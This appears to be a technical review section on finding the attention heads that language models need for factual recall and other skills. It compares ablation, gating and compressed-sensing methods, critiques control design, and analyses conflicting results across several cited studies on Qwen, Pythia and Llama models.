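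Gradient-based methods need much less computation because they estimate every component's effect at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two of them on six tasks in five models. The sets of heads and MLP layers that the two methods selected for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. The sets that one of the methods selected for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56). A list of critical components can therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

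These searches are all for necessary heads. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) also look for sets of heads that are sufficient. They ablate five neighbouring layers at a time to find the sensitive layers, remove all the heads in those layers, then add back random subsets to see which ones restore performance. They tested grammar and arithmetic in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, but not factual recall.

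### Learning a gate for every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and train only the gates, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term favors gate values that make the right answer $y$ probable. The second uses $\sigma^{-1}$, which rises as a gate opens, to gently push gates open when $\lambda$ is positive and shut when it is negative.

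Nam and colleagues first train the gates without this pressure, then train them further from that starting point in two separate runs, one with each sign of $\lambda$. If a gate stays open under pressure to close, the head helps with the task ("facilitating"). If it stays shut under pressure to open, the head hurts performance on the task ("interfering"). If the gate follows the pressure in both runs, the head is irrelevant. The training takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

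In Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 27.4% of heads were facilitating for commonsense questions and 52.6% for mathematics. But the set of facilitating heads changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. For commonsense questions in Llama-3.2-3B, 75.4% of heads were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, and only 4.5% in all ten. They conclude that a model contains several sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Finding one such set in a single run therefore doesn't show that those particular heads are necessary.

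### Finding a few heads with compressed sensing

Bair and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations by switching off many heads at once. Suppose that accuracy drops sharply in two tests and in no others, and that only one head was off in both of them and on in the rest. That head is the obvious suspect, although no test removed it alone. Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, applies this reasoning to many heads and noisy results. The model is

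$$y = \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Each row of $\Phi$ describes one test, or mask, with a 1 for every head that is off and a 0 for every head that is on. The vector $y$ holds the accuracy in each test, $x$ holds the unknown effect of removing each head, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, including interactions between heads. Bair and colleagues estimate $x$ with a Lasso regression, which also fits the model's baseline accuracy $\beta_0$:

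$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

$M$ is the number of masks. The first term penalises poor predictions of accuracy, and the second penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative values in $\hat{x}$ are the critical ones.

The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter for the task, and additivity, meaning that the damage from removing several heads is about the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If both assumptions hold, the number of masks needed to find $k$ critical heads among $N$ grows roughly with $k\log(N/k)$ rather than with $N$.

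For GSM8K, Bair and colleagues used 100 masks that each switched off about 2% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 20 heads. Each head was off in about two masks. The table shows the change in performance, in percentage points, after ablating the five heads each method found.

| Skill | Greedy search (5,120 evaluations) | One head at a time (1,024) | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −55.4 | −47.9 | −48.4 (100 evaluations) |
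| Programming | −20.0 | −17.0 | −16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | −87.5 | −59.9 | −85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | −59.3 | −43.4 | −34.5 (100) |

Across three runs, ablating five of the 1,024 heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of about 41 points, from a baseline of 78.5%, and scores on four general benchmarks by about 1 point. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points. Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, accounted for 35 of the roughly 41 points lost, so the number of critical heads may be closer to two than five.

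This result concerns arithmetic reasoning, not recall of facts, and keeping only the critical heads does not preserve the skill.

Tuning reduces the saving. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks at three densities each, and keeping the setting whose heads do the most damage when removed. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, which is more than testing every head once but far fewer than greedy search.

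Additivity is the more doubtful assumption for factual recall. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which applies the same regression to 1,152 heads, uses the additive model only to rank them. For mathematics, ignoring interactions seems to do little harm. Bair and colleagues used 300 evaluations and reduced GSM8K performance about as much as a method that models interactions did with 500, although that method searched only three layers. But in recall, several heads may be able to stand in for one another. If 100 masks each disable 2% of heads, any given pair is disabled together in only 0.04 masks on average, so the regression would almost never detect that two heads back each other up.

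### Counting heads when accuracy has a threshold

Venkatesh's count of the removals needed for an 80% loss, called heads-to-80%, uses greedy search. If $P_0$ is the intact model's performance and $P_k$ its performance after $k$ ablations, most damaging first, then

$$\text{heads-to-80\%} = \min\left\{k : \frac{P_0 - P_k}{P_0} \ge 0.8\right\}$$

A low number suggests that performance depends on a few heads. But when performance is measured by accuracy, the number also depends on how far ahead the right answer was to begin with.

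Suppose that ten heads each add 0.5 to the score of "Paris", and that "Paris" scores 2.0 higher than "Rome", the only other candidate. The rest of the model must then contribute 3.0 more to "Rome" than to "Paris". Suppose also that the correct answer has the same lead for every fact in the test, and that the other heads don't compensate for a missing one.

| Heads removed | Lead of the right answer | Its probability | Accuracy |
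|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 88% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.0 | 50% | tie |
| 5 | −0.5 | 38% | 0% |

Removing any four of the ten heads erases the lead, so accuracy can collapse even though each removal has the same effect on the score. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the fourth head removed was critical and the first three were idle. If the lead were 1.0, two removals would be enough, and if it were 4.0, it would take eight. Two models can therefore use their heads in the same way and still have very different values of heads-to-80%.

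Venkatesh's data are consistent with this effect. Pythia-6.9B had a larger average lead on the easier facts, which all three Pythia models knew, than on the full set of facts it could answer. Breaking recall of the easier facts also took many more ablations. The larger lead may not be the only cause, since the most important heads also changed.

Researchers should therefore report the change in score difference, or in the log-probability of the right answer, alongside accuracy. Accuracy is especially uninformative near 0% or 100%. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where an ablation might greatly reduce its confidence without changing any answers. The log-probability could still change in both cases.

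Score differences also show whether a model has lost its preference or now prefers the wrong answer. When Venkatesh ablated the top head of Qwen2.5-1.5B on indirect object identification, the right name's score went from 1.368 above the wrong name's to 1.030 below it. The difference fell by 175%, whereas accuracy can't fall by more than 100%.

### Controls

To show that certain heads are critical, researchers need to compare them with the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers. Huang selected the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal hurt copying most, and four of them were in the first two layers. Removing each one separately lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 random sets of either kind did as much damage.

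Matching controls by layer is difficult when few heads are left to choose from. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that when up to 512 heads were removed, some layers had too few unselected heads for a separate control group. The problem is worse for KV heads, because Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has only two per layer, so the only possible control for one is the other. Venkatesh's controls for factual recall were in other layers, which leaves open whether any half of the first layer's attention would be equally important.

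Random controls also don't solve the problem of the ten equal heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, a random set of four would almost never come entirely from those ten, so the four that a search happened to select would look special. Repeating the search without those four would reveal the others.

Researchers should select heads using one set of facts and measure the damage using another. The largest of 1,000 noisy estimates is probably too large, and the selected heads might matter only for the countries or athletes in the sample. Huang chose heads on one half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (a correlation of 0.974), but it might be less stable for a set of varied facts.

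Researchers need to test unrelated tasks to show that the heads do something specific. Huang's five heads affected copying more than addition, but the difference was not statistically significant and shrank in a larger run. Li and Subramani compared removing the components selected for a task with removing those selected for other tasks. Removing the task's own components lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 points more with one selection method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. These sets included MLP layers, so the result does not rule out task-specific heads, but it shows that having a larger effect than a random control is not enough to establish specificity.

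A model can also answer wrongly when it still has the fact but fails at the format. It may repeat itself, stop early or no longer pick an option from a list. Bair and colleagues suspect something like this in two small Llama models, where removing one head lowered scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests to chance but left most other tasks almost unaffected. Researchers can check for format failures by reading the outputs and comparing the model's score for the right answer with its scores for plausible alternatives.

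Researchers also need to test the same facts with several prompt wordings. Nam and colleagues used five simple tasks, such as producing antonyms, to train gates on the attention heads of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The gates were meant to stop the model from inferring a task from examples while preserving its ability to follow instructions. They then tested the gated model on capital cities, which were not in the training tasks. Accuracy fell to zero when the prompt gave ten examples of countries and their capitals, but the model could still name capitals when the prompt described the task in words and gave one example.

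## Experiments in which recall collapses, and those in which it does not

In experiments that remove attention heads and then test recall, some models fail almost completely after one ablation, while others still answer many questions after losing a hundred heads. Venkatesh found the sharpest contrast by running the same test on three Qwen2.5 models and three Pythia models.

### One ablation in Qwen2.5, dozens in Pythia

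The test uses 493 short prompts from ten domains, including geography, chemistry, sport and mythology. Each has a one-token answer, such as "Au" for the chemical symbol for gold. Venkatesh compiled a new set because existing sets often have longer answers or require several facts at once.

No model could recall all 493 facts, so Venkatesh first tested each model on every fact it could recall. A separate test used only the facts that all three models in the family could recall, so that larger models would not be tested on harder facts than smaller ones. The table gives heads-to-80%, the number of ablations needed to destroy 80% of performance, for both sets of facts.

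| Model | Query heads | Own facts | Heads-to-80% on own facts | Shared facts | Heads-to-80% on shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 91 | 135 | 84 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 265 | 36 | 84 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 357 | 4 | 84 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 267 | 1 | 230 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 299 | 1 | 230 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 330 | 1 | 230 | 1 |

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical component is in the first layer (layer 0). Ablation there reduced accuracy to 0.017 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.048 in Qwen2.5-7B, which Venkatesh reports as losses of 97.2% and 92.8%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it left accuracy at 0.345, a loss of only 36.4%.

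These percentages imply that the intact models scored about 61%, 67% and 54%. These match the share of the 493 facts that each model recalled, which suggests that accuracy was measured over all 493. If so, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 299 correct answers to about eight.

The accuracy threshold is unlikely to explain a loss this large. Some of the 299 answers must have outscored their alternatives by wider margins than others, so a small change in scores would have overturned only those with narrow margins. Qwen2.5-1.5B needs its first layer to answer these questions, whatever that layer does. The comparison with Pythia is less certain.

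### What counts as one head

Venkatesh disabled whole KV heads in the Qwen models, so each ablation removes six query heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. In the indirect object identification results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five most important heads are query heads 6 to 10 of layer 0. All five belong to the same KV head, so their results come from a single ablation.

On shared facts, Venkatesh compares 50 ablations in Pythia-1.4B with one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the gap is smaller when counted in query heads. The 50 ablations remove 50 query heads, or 13% of Pythia-1.4B's total, while the single ablation removes six, or 1.8% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's. Pythia-1.4B therefore still had to lose about seven times as large a share.

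It is also unclear how much of layer 0 Venkatesh removed. In the text, Venkatesh attributes the 97.2% and 92.8% figures to removing the single top KV head, but the caption of the results table describes ablating all the layer's attention heads. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the text gives an accuracy of 0.017 after removing KV head 1 alone. Either both interventions had the same effect to three decimal places or one of the descriptions is wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one KV head would remove only a quarter of the layer's attention.

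Venkatesh also zeroed the KV head's output. Replacing that output with its average would show how much of the collapse comes from losing information about the question.

### How many ablations Qwen2.5-0.5B needs

Venkatesh gives two different ablation counts for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest Qwen model. The results table lists one, and Venkatesh repeats in the text that all three Qwen models need exactly one, but a few lines later gives eight for this model.

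Eight fits the other measurements better. The most important head in this model is in layer 4, and ablating all the attention in both layer 0 and layer 4 left 12.7% accuracy. If this is on the same scale as the other accuracies, it is a 77% loss from an intact score of about 54%, which is less damage than the table attributes to one KV head.

The correct number matters because Venkatesh describes a "discrete phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, at which recall becomes concentrated in a single bottleneck. If Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight ablations, it loses 56 of its 336 query heads, or about 17%. This is a larger share than Pythia-1.4B needed to lose, although the Qwen model uses grouped-query attention. If it needs only one, the bottleneck moves from layer 4 to layer 0 as the models grow, but recall is equally concentrated in all three. Even with the higher count, three model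 sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual one.

### Easier facts and different prompts

The Pythia results depend on which facts Venkatesh tested. Recall in Pythia-6.9B collapsed after 93 heads were ablated on the shared facts, but after only four on the model's own larger set. Four of 1,024 heads is 0.4% of the model's attention, a smaller share than one KV head in any of the Qwen models. By this measure, Pythia-6.9B, which uses standard multi-head attention, has the most concentrated recall in the experiment.

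The shared set contains only facts that Pythia-160M also recalled, so it leaves out 273 of the 357 facts that Pythia-6.9B recalled. On average, the right answer led by 1.098 on the shared facts and by 0.647 on the larger set. This gap could account for much of the difference between 93 and four.

It can't account for everything Venkatesh reports about this model. Venkatesh reports that removing layer 16 causes 100% damage on the model's own facts, while removing any one layer causes no more than 30% damage on the shared facts. These results conflict, because the 84 shared facts are by definition among the model's own 357, so a model that got all 357 wrong must also have got all 84 wrong. Venkatesh may have used different samples or measures for the two results, but without knowing which, it is hard to judge how reliable the count of four is.

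The count for Pythia-160M is puzzling too. The definition of heads-to-80% implies that the model kept more than a fifth of its performance with 134 of its 144 heads switched off. Ten heads may be enough to carry some subjects to the end of the prompt, and some answers may hardly depend on the subject. For example, "four" is a reasonable guess from the last few words of "The FIFA World Cup is held every".

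Venkatesh also tested the families on different prompts. The Qwen models shared 230 facts and the Pythia models 84, so the comparison of 50 ablations with one involves two different sets of facts. Venkatesh used plain sentences for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen. A Qwen model therefore had to process the question format as well as recall the fact, and damage to the first layer could disrupt either.

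One control result may also point to a problem with the prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablations at every layer except layer 0 improved accuracy. This makes layer 0 stand out, but it is surprising that removing attention helped even at the layers that would normally carry the answer to the end of the prompt. Perhaps the intact model had stored more of the facts than it produced in this format. Running both model families on the same facts in both formats would test this.

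Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped-query attention but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Recall collapses in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B whether or not that explanation is correct.

### A tenth of the heads in Llama

In Llama-3.1-8B, recall fell sharply only when about a hundred heads were disabled. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) split 570 reasoning problems into 3,402 smaller questions and labelled each with the ability it required, such as knowledge recall, retrieval or calculation. They trained a classifier to predict each label from the outputs of the model's attention heads, then ranked the heads by their influence on its predictions.

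One experiment tested the ranking of recall heads by masking the top ones. Masking multiplied their outputs by about 0.001, which is nearly the same as zeroing them. The model then scored 38.4% on recall questions, compared with 83.8% when the same number of random heads were masked.

The selection rule picks out 105 recall heads, or 10.3% of the model's 1,024, and these are presumably the ones Ma and colleagues masked. That share is close to the 9% to 13% of heads that had to be removed from Pythia-1.4B in Venkatesh's test. Masking a smaller set might do as much harm, because the ranking came from a classifier and not from a search for the most damaging heads.

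The scores also measure whether each answer changed, not whether it was correct. Ma and colleagues counted an answer as unaffected if it was similar enough in wording or meaning to the one the model gave before the intervention. By this measure, masking the recall heads changed about 62% of the answers. Some of the changed answers could still be right, and some of the unchanged ones could have been wrong from the start.

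The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Recall heads | Share of all heads | Recall score, recall heads masked | Recall score, random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 105 | 10.3% | 38.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 10.3% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 115 | 10.0% | 35.4% | 77.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 200 | 13.0% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 118 | 11.5% | 41.4% | 38.4% |

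In Yi-1.5-6B, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, masking random heads did slightly more damage than masking the recall heads. In Qwen3-8B, masking random heads changed nearly half the answers. Much of the loss in that model therefore came from removing a tenth of the heads, regardless of which ones. Ma and colleagues did not match the random heads to the recall heads by layer.

Many of the questions are not clean tests of factual recall either. One problem asks what every person talks out of and lists "mouth" among the options. A smaller question derived from it asks which part of the body people mainly use for verbal communication, and Ma and colleagues label this as knowledge recall. But the prompt also includes the original problem, so the model can already see the answer among the options.

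This may explain why masking the heads associated with in-context retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the recall score to 33.3%, while masking the recall heads lowered it only to 38.4%. The percentages fit a test of 99 questions, so the difference is only five answers. On a second measure of similarity, masking the recall heads did more damage. Still, if models can find some of the answers in the prompt, retrieval heads should matter for those answers.

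The Llama result shows that a selected tenth of the heads can matter much more than a random tenth, but not that recall depends on a few heads or that the selected heads carry stored facts.

### One head in a conflict between memory and prompt

In an earlier study, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found that a single head had a strong effect when the prompt contradicted the model's memory. They gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model could answer "Warsaw" from memory or copy "London" from the prompt. Pairing each of 248 countries with every wrong capital produced 62,992 prompts.

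Yu and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find heads that favoured either the true capital or the one in the prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, they identified head 7 of layer 15 as a "memory head" because it favoured the true capital. They then tried multiplying the head's value vectors by different numbers, and −0.7 worked best. On the examples used to choose this multiplier, it switched more than 80% of the answers from the true capital to the one in the prompt. On all 62,992 prompts, answers from memory fell from 43% to 4%, while answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%.

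A negative multiplier makes the head push against the answer it used to support, which is a larger change than switching the head off. Suppose "Warsaw" leads "London" by 1.2 and the memory head supplies 1.0 of this lead. Zeroing the head leaves "Warsaw" ahead by 0.2, so the answer stays the same even though the head supplied most of the lead. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 lowers the lead by 1.7 and puts "London" ahead by 0.5.

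The conflict also makes the answer easier to overturn. "London" is a likely answer only because it appears in the prompt. Without the false statement, "Warsaw" might be far more likely than any other city, and the model might still produce it with the memory head removed. The experiment shows that the head can influence the choice between two available answers. To show that the head is necessary, Yu and colleagues would have had to remove it and ask for the capital without suggesting another city.

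Their other results also suggest that the head is one contributor among several. Amplifying it raised the share of answers from memory from 43% to only 50%, and scaling down another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect. Venkatesh tested the same model on a broader set of facts without a conflict and needed at least 36 ablations to destroy 80% of the model's performance.

The intervention also changed the form of the answers. The number of responses beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of the latter then gave the city in the prompt. The intact model had often repeated the country without naming any city. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning down the head may make the model attend more to the prompt and copy its wording, which would be a broader change than losing access to a capital.

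The head does seem to be related to geography, since many of the strongest directions its weights add to the residual stream correspond to words such as "Italian", "Greece" and "Japan". But the same intervention did not have the same effect on CounterFact, a set of prompts covering many kinds of fact. There, both true answers and answers from the prompt became less common, and invalid answers became more common.

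### A single unit for countries in GPT-2 small

A more recent method also points to a very small component for facts about countries, although it measures how much a component contributes to recall, not how much recall is lost when the component is removed. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced Spectral Circuit Analysis, which ranks components by how a model's weights would have to change to improve its answers. They write five paraphrases of each prompt and average the resulting gradients to reduce the influence of wording. They then look for directions common to the gradients of different prompts, and score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions.

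Zhang and colleagues divided GPT-2 small into 168 units (144 attention heads and 24 MLP matrices). Two of their twelve tasks were to name the country of a given capital and of a famous person. The same components mattered for both, so they grouped the two tasks as a factual recall family.

Zhang and colleagues tested a set of units by keeping only the part of the residual stream that lay along the set's directions and measuring how much this raised the right answer's score relative to a wrong one. The set for facts about countries contains one unit in the results table, but they describe it in the text as containing two heads. It raised the right answer's relative score by 0.59 when the prompt named a capital and by 0.82 when it named a person, which multiplies the odds of the right country against the wrong one by about 1.8 and 2.3.

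The paper calls factual recall "highly localized" partly because the effects are 68 and 119 standard deviations above those of random sets of the same size. But a single random unit barely affects these tasks, so even a moderate gain is many standard deviations from the average, and such large numbers do not show that the unit accounts for most of the recall. A set of nine general-purpose units, which helped with all twelve tasks, raised the right answer much more than the single unit did, by 1.47 for capitals and 1.25 for people.

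The country unit also doesn't cover factual recall as a whole, and appears to specialize in countries. In another task that relies on stored facts, naming a famous person's profession, the unit lowered the right answer by 0.11.

Zhang and colleagues also single out head L8H11 as especially important for matching capitals to countries; it raised the right answer by 0.40. In the same model, Lv and colleagues had found L9H8 and L10H0 most important for producing the capital of a given country. These findings are compatible because the studies differ in method and in the direction of the question, but they make it less likely that one head handles everything to do with capitals.

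The experiment is closest to a test of sufficiency, since it measures what a unit's directions can do alone. It does not show whether recall would fail without that unit. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the outputs of top-ranked heads with outputs from a different prompt, but they used this test to compare methods of ranking heads and did not report how many replacements made recall fail. They also applied their method to Pythia-160M, where it ranked heads about as well as established methods or better. For that model, Venkatesh's count of 135 ablations is still the more direct evidence about necessity.

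### Redundant routes and copied answers

Hochman and colleagues found that most of the facts they tested could be retrieved through alternative sets of layers. This makes a single bottleneck in the middle of the model less likely for most facts, but it does not rule out one in the first layer, because all the alternative routes could depend on the same early step. The result cannot be compared directly with heads-to-80% because they did not remove heads.

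Other reports of a few important heads are about retrieval from the prompt and provide little evidence about stored facts. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma 4 models. They placed a website's name and IP address in the prompt and asked the model to repeat one of them. After several rounds of filtering, they kept one to nine heads per model.

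The number is small partly because Kadir and colleagues kept a head only if removing it harmed copying more than it harmed other tasks, such as arithmetic or explaining what "IP" stands for. A head that the model needed for every task could therefore be excluded. They used the selected heads to detect when a model was retrieving network information. The range of one to nine is therefore not the number of heads that must be removed before retrieval fails, and it cannot be used to estimate that number for factual recall in Gemma.

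### The results side by side

The table counts query heads, so one KV head in Qwen2.5 appears as six or seven.

| Source | Model and test | Heads removed | Loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | Qwen2.5-1.5B, own facts | 6 of 336, or all 12 in layer 0 | 97.2% of accuracy | Ablations in other layers improved accuracy |
| Venkatesh | Qwen2.5-7B, own facts | 7 of 784, or all 28 in layer 0 | 92.8% of accuracy | Other layers, with a similar pattern |
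| Venkatesh | Qwen2.5-0.5B, own facts | 7 of 336 (table) or 56 (text) | At least 80% | None reported |
| Venkatesh | Pythia-160M, shared facts | 135 of 144 | At least 80% | None reported |
| Venkatesh | Pythia-1.4B, shared facts | 50 of 384 (36 on own facts) | At least 80% | None reported |
| Venkatesh | Pythia-6.9B, shared facts | 93 of 1,024 (4 on own facts) | At least 80% | None reported |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, recall questions | 105 of 1,024 | 62% of answers changed | Random heads changed 16% |
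| Ma and colleagues | Yi-1.5-6B, recall questions | 118 of 1,024 | 59% of answers changed | Random heads changed 62% |
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B, capitals with a false answer in the prompt | None; 1 of 384 reversed | Answers from memory fell from 43% to 4% | No random heads |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, country of a capital | None; directions of 1 of 168 units kept | No loss measured; right answer gained 0.59 | Random sets of the same size had much smaller effects |

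## Whether the critical heads are specific to facts

Ablating a head can destroy factual recall for at least three reasons. The head may store facts, so that its weights turn "France" into "Paris". It may carry facts from one position to another, or carry the names the model uses to look up facts. Or the model may depend on the head for nearly everything, in which case recall fails along with arithmetic, grammar and other abilities.

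A recall test can't distinguish these, because accuracy falls in all three cases. Researchers also need an off-task control, in which they ablate the same head and test the model on something that requires no stored facts. If the model can no longer name capitals but still copies words from its prompt, adds numbers and predicts ordinary text, the head isn't essential to everything the model does. If the model fails at all of these tasks, the collapse in recall is weak evidence that the head is specific to facts.

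To test whether a head stores a fact or only moves it, researchers can compare the head's input with its output. A head that stores the fact should add "Paris" to the residual stream even when "Paris" can't be decoded from the vectors it attends to. If MLP layers have already looked up the fact and the head only moves it, "Paris" should be decodable from both the input and the output. If the head joins the pieces of a name, "Paris" should be decodable from neither, because the lookup happens later. Geva and colleagues ran a rough version of this test and found that a single head's weights could map a subject to its answer in about a third of cases, which suggests that some late heads do store facts.

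The breadth of the loss also helps show whether a head stores facts. Ablating a head that does should remove only a limited set of them, perhaps capitals but not chemical symbols. When Venkatesh ablated half of the attention in the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model lost nearly all its answers across ten domains. That attention is unlikely to store facts about everything from sport to mythology. It remains unclear whether the layer in that model carries something specific to recall or something that every task needs.

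### Heads that many tasks need

While looking for heads that matter for mathematics, programming and other skills, Bair and colleagues also found a few that mattered for several skills at once, which they call universal heads. All three of their Llama models and two of their three Qwen2.5 models had them, typically in the first or second layer. The table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, when they separately ablated each of the three universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

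| Task | Intact score | L1H29 ablated | L1H31 ablated | L0H31 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.5 | −77.3 | −77.2 | −9.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 68.3 | −68.3 | −68.3 | −68.3 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 79.3 | −49.3 | −47.8 | −32.4 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 55.2 | −32.4 | −32.8 | −3.5 |
| Broad exam (MMLU) | 68.0 | −44.8 | −0.2 | −4.4 |
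| WMDP, biology | 72.5 | −47.4 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| Swearing on request | 100.0 | −0.25 | −16.7 | −12.5 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.9 |

Ablating L1H29 lowered scores by an average of 81.3 points on two mathematics tests and 37.9 points on four general benchmarks. The MMLU score fell to 23.2%, about what guessing among four options would give. The model had lost more than facts, since it gave every option an extremely low probability. On GSM8K it often repeated one sentence of its working, and on one programming test it always wrote a function that checks for prime numbers, whatever the question. A model in this state would probably also fail to name the capital of France, and a researcher who tested only capitals might wrongly conclude that L1H29 was specific to geography.

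"Universal" is a slight exaggeration, since rhyming survived all three ablations and swearing mostly did. The swearing score counts profanities, so a model stuck repeating one might still score well. L1H31 is harder to explain, because the model could barely do arithmetic without it but answered MMLU and WMDP questions as well as before.

Answer length may be part of the reason. By default, the evaluation software that Bair and colleagues used has a model answer MMLU and WMDP questions with a single letter, but for ARC-Challenge it compares the probabilities of written-out answers. Without L1H31, the model may still get one token right but go wrong over several. BoolQ doesn't fit this explanation, because its answers are just yes or no and its score still fell by 22.3 points.

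L1H29 and L1H31 also share keys and values, because Llama-3.1-8B has four query heads per KV head, but they affect different tasks. An experiment that disables a whole KV head, as Venkatesh's did, would merge the two effects.

Comparisons with random heads can't show whether a critical head is universal. When Bair and colleagues ablated five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. But five heads drawn at random from the model's 1,024 will include one of the three universal heads about 1.5% of the time.

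Bair and colleagues also excluded universal heads from their lists before reporting which heads were specific to mathematics or programming. Otherwise, the mathematics list would have included some heads whose removal also lowers scores on general benchmarks.

### What the first-layer collapse in Qwen2.5 has in common with universal heads

One of the universal heads Bair and colleagues identified in Qwen2.5-7B is L0H3, the fourth query head of the first layer. Its KV head serves query heads 0 to 6 of that layer, including head 0, which Venkatesh lists as the most important for recall. The ablation that produced the collapse Venkatesh found therefore also switched off L0H3, whether it covered that KV head or the whole layer.

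Ablating L0H3 alone lowered scores by 40.5 points in mathematics and 43.5 in programming, so the group of heads that recall depends on includes at least one that matters for other tasks. But scores on general benchmarks, including MMLU, fell by an average of only 5.1 points, far less than when L1H29 was ablated in Llama. The loss of L0H3 alone is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse of recall. The other six query heads in the group may matter more, or recall may continue without any one of the seven but not without all of them. Bair and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model, which may not be the version Venkatesh tested.

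Venkatesh's results on other tasks are more direct evidence. Indirect object identification requires no stored facts, because both names appear in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the heads that mattered most for this task belong to the same first-layer KV head that recall depends on. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most important head is also in the first layer, and ablating it reduced the correct name's lead from 0.791 to 0.082, a loss of 89.6%. A unit that stored facts, or carried only facts, should not be essential for tracking names.

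Another of Venkatesh's tasks doesn't settle whether the first-layer unit is necessary for everything, because that unit may not have been ablated. In this task, the model sees a random sequence of tokens in which A is followed by B, and must predict B when A appears again. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B each lost 80% of their performance only after six ablations. If the first-layer unit were necessary for everything, ablating it alone should have been enough. However, Venkatesh scored the heads for this task by how strongly they attended to the relevant earlier position, not by how much damage their removal did. A first-layer head that prepares the tokens for later heads could score low by this measure.

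In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most important head for factual recall is in layer 4, while the most important head for name-tracking is in layer 23. The two tasks can therefore rely on partly separate heads in this model family, at least in a model where no single first-layer unit dominates.

Venkatesh did not run a simple off-task control with the first-layer KV head ablated, such as measuring perplexity on ordinary text or asking the model to repeat a word from its prompt. The name-tracking control ablated a randomly chosen head in the middle of the model, which shows that not every ablation is harmful. Until someone runs an off-task control, the name-tracking results suggest that Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B more likely need the first-layer KV head to process their prompts than to recall facts.

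An exploratory result from two related models also suggests that early heads in this family can be critical for tasks other than recall. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) tested two reasoning models that DeepSeek derived from Qwen2.5. When Mishra scored heads by their effect on the model's final answer, one head accounted for at least 96% of the total in each model. Ablating that head lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that require far more arithmetic than factual knowledge.

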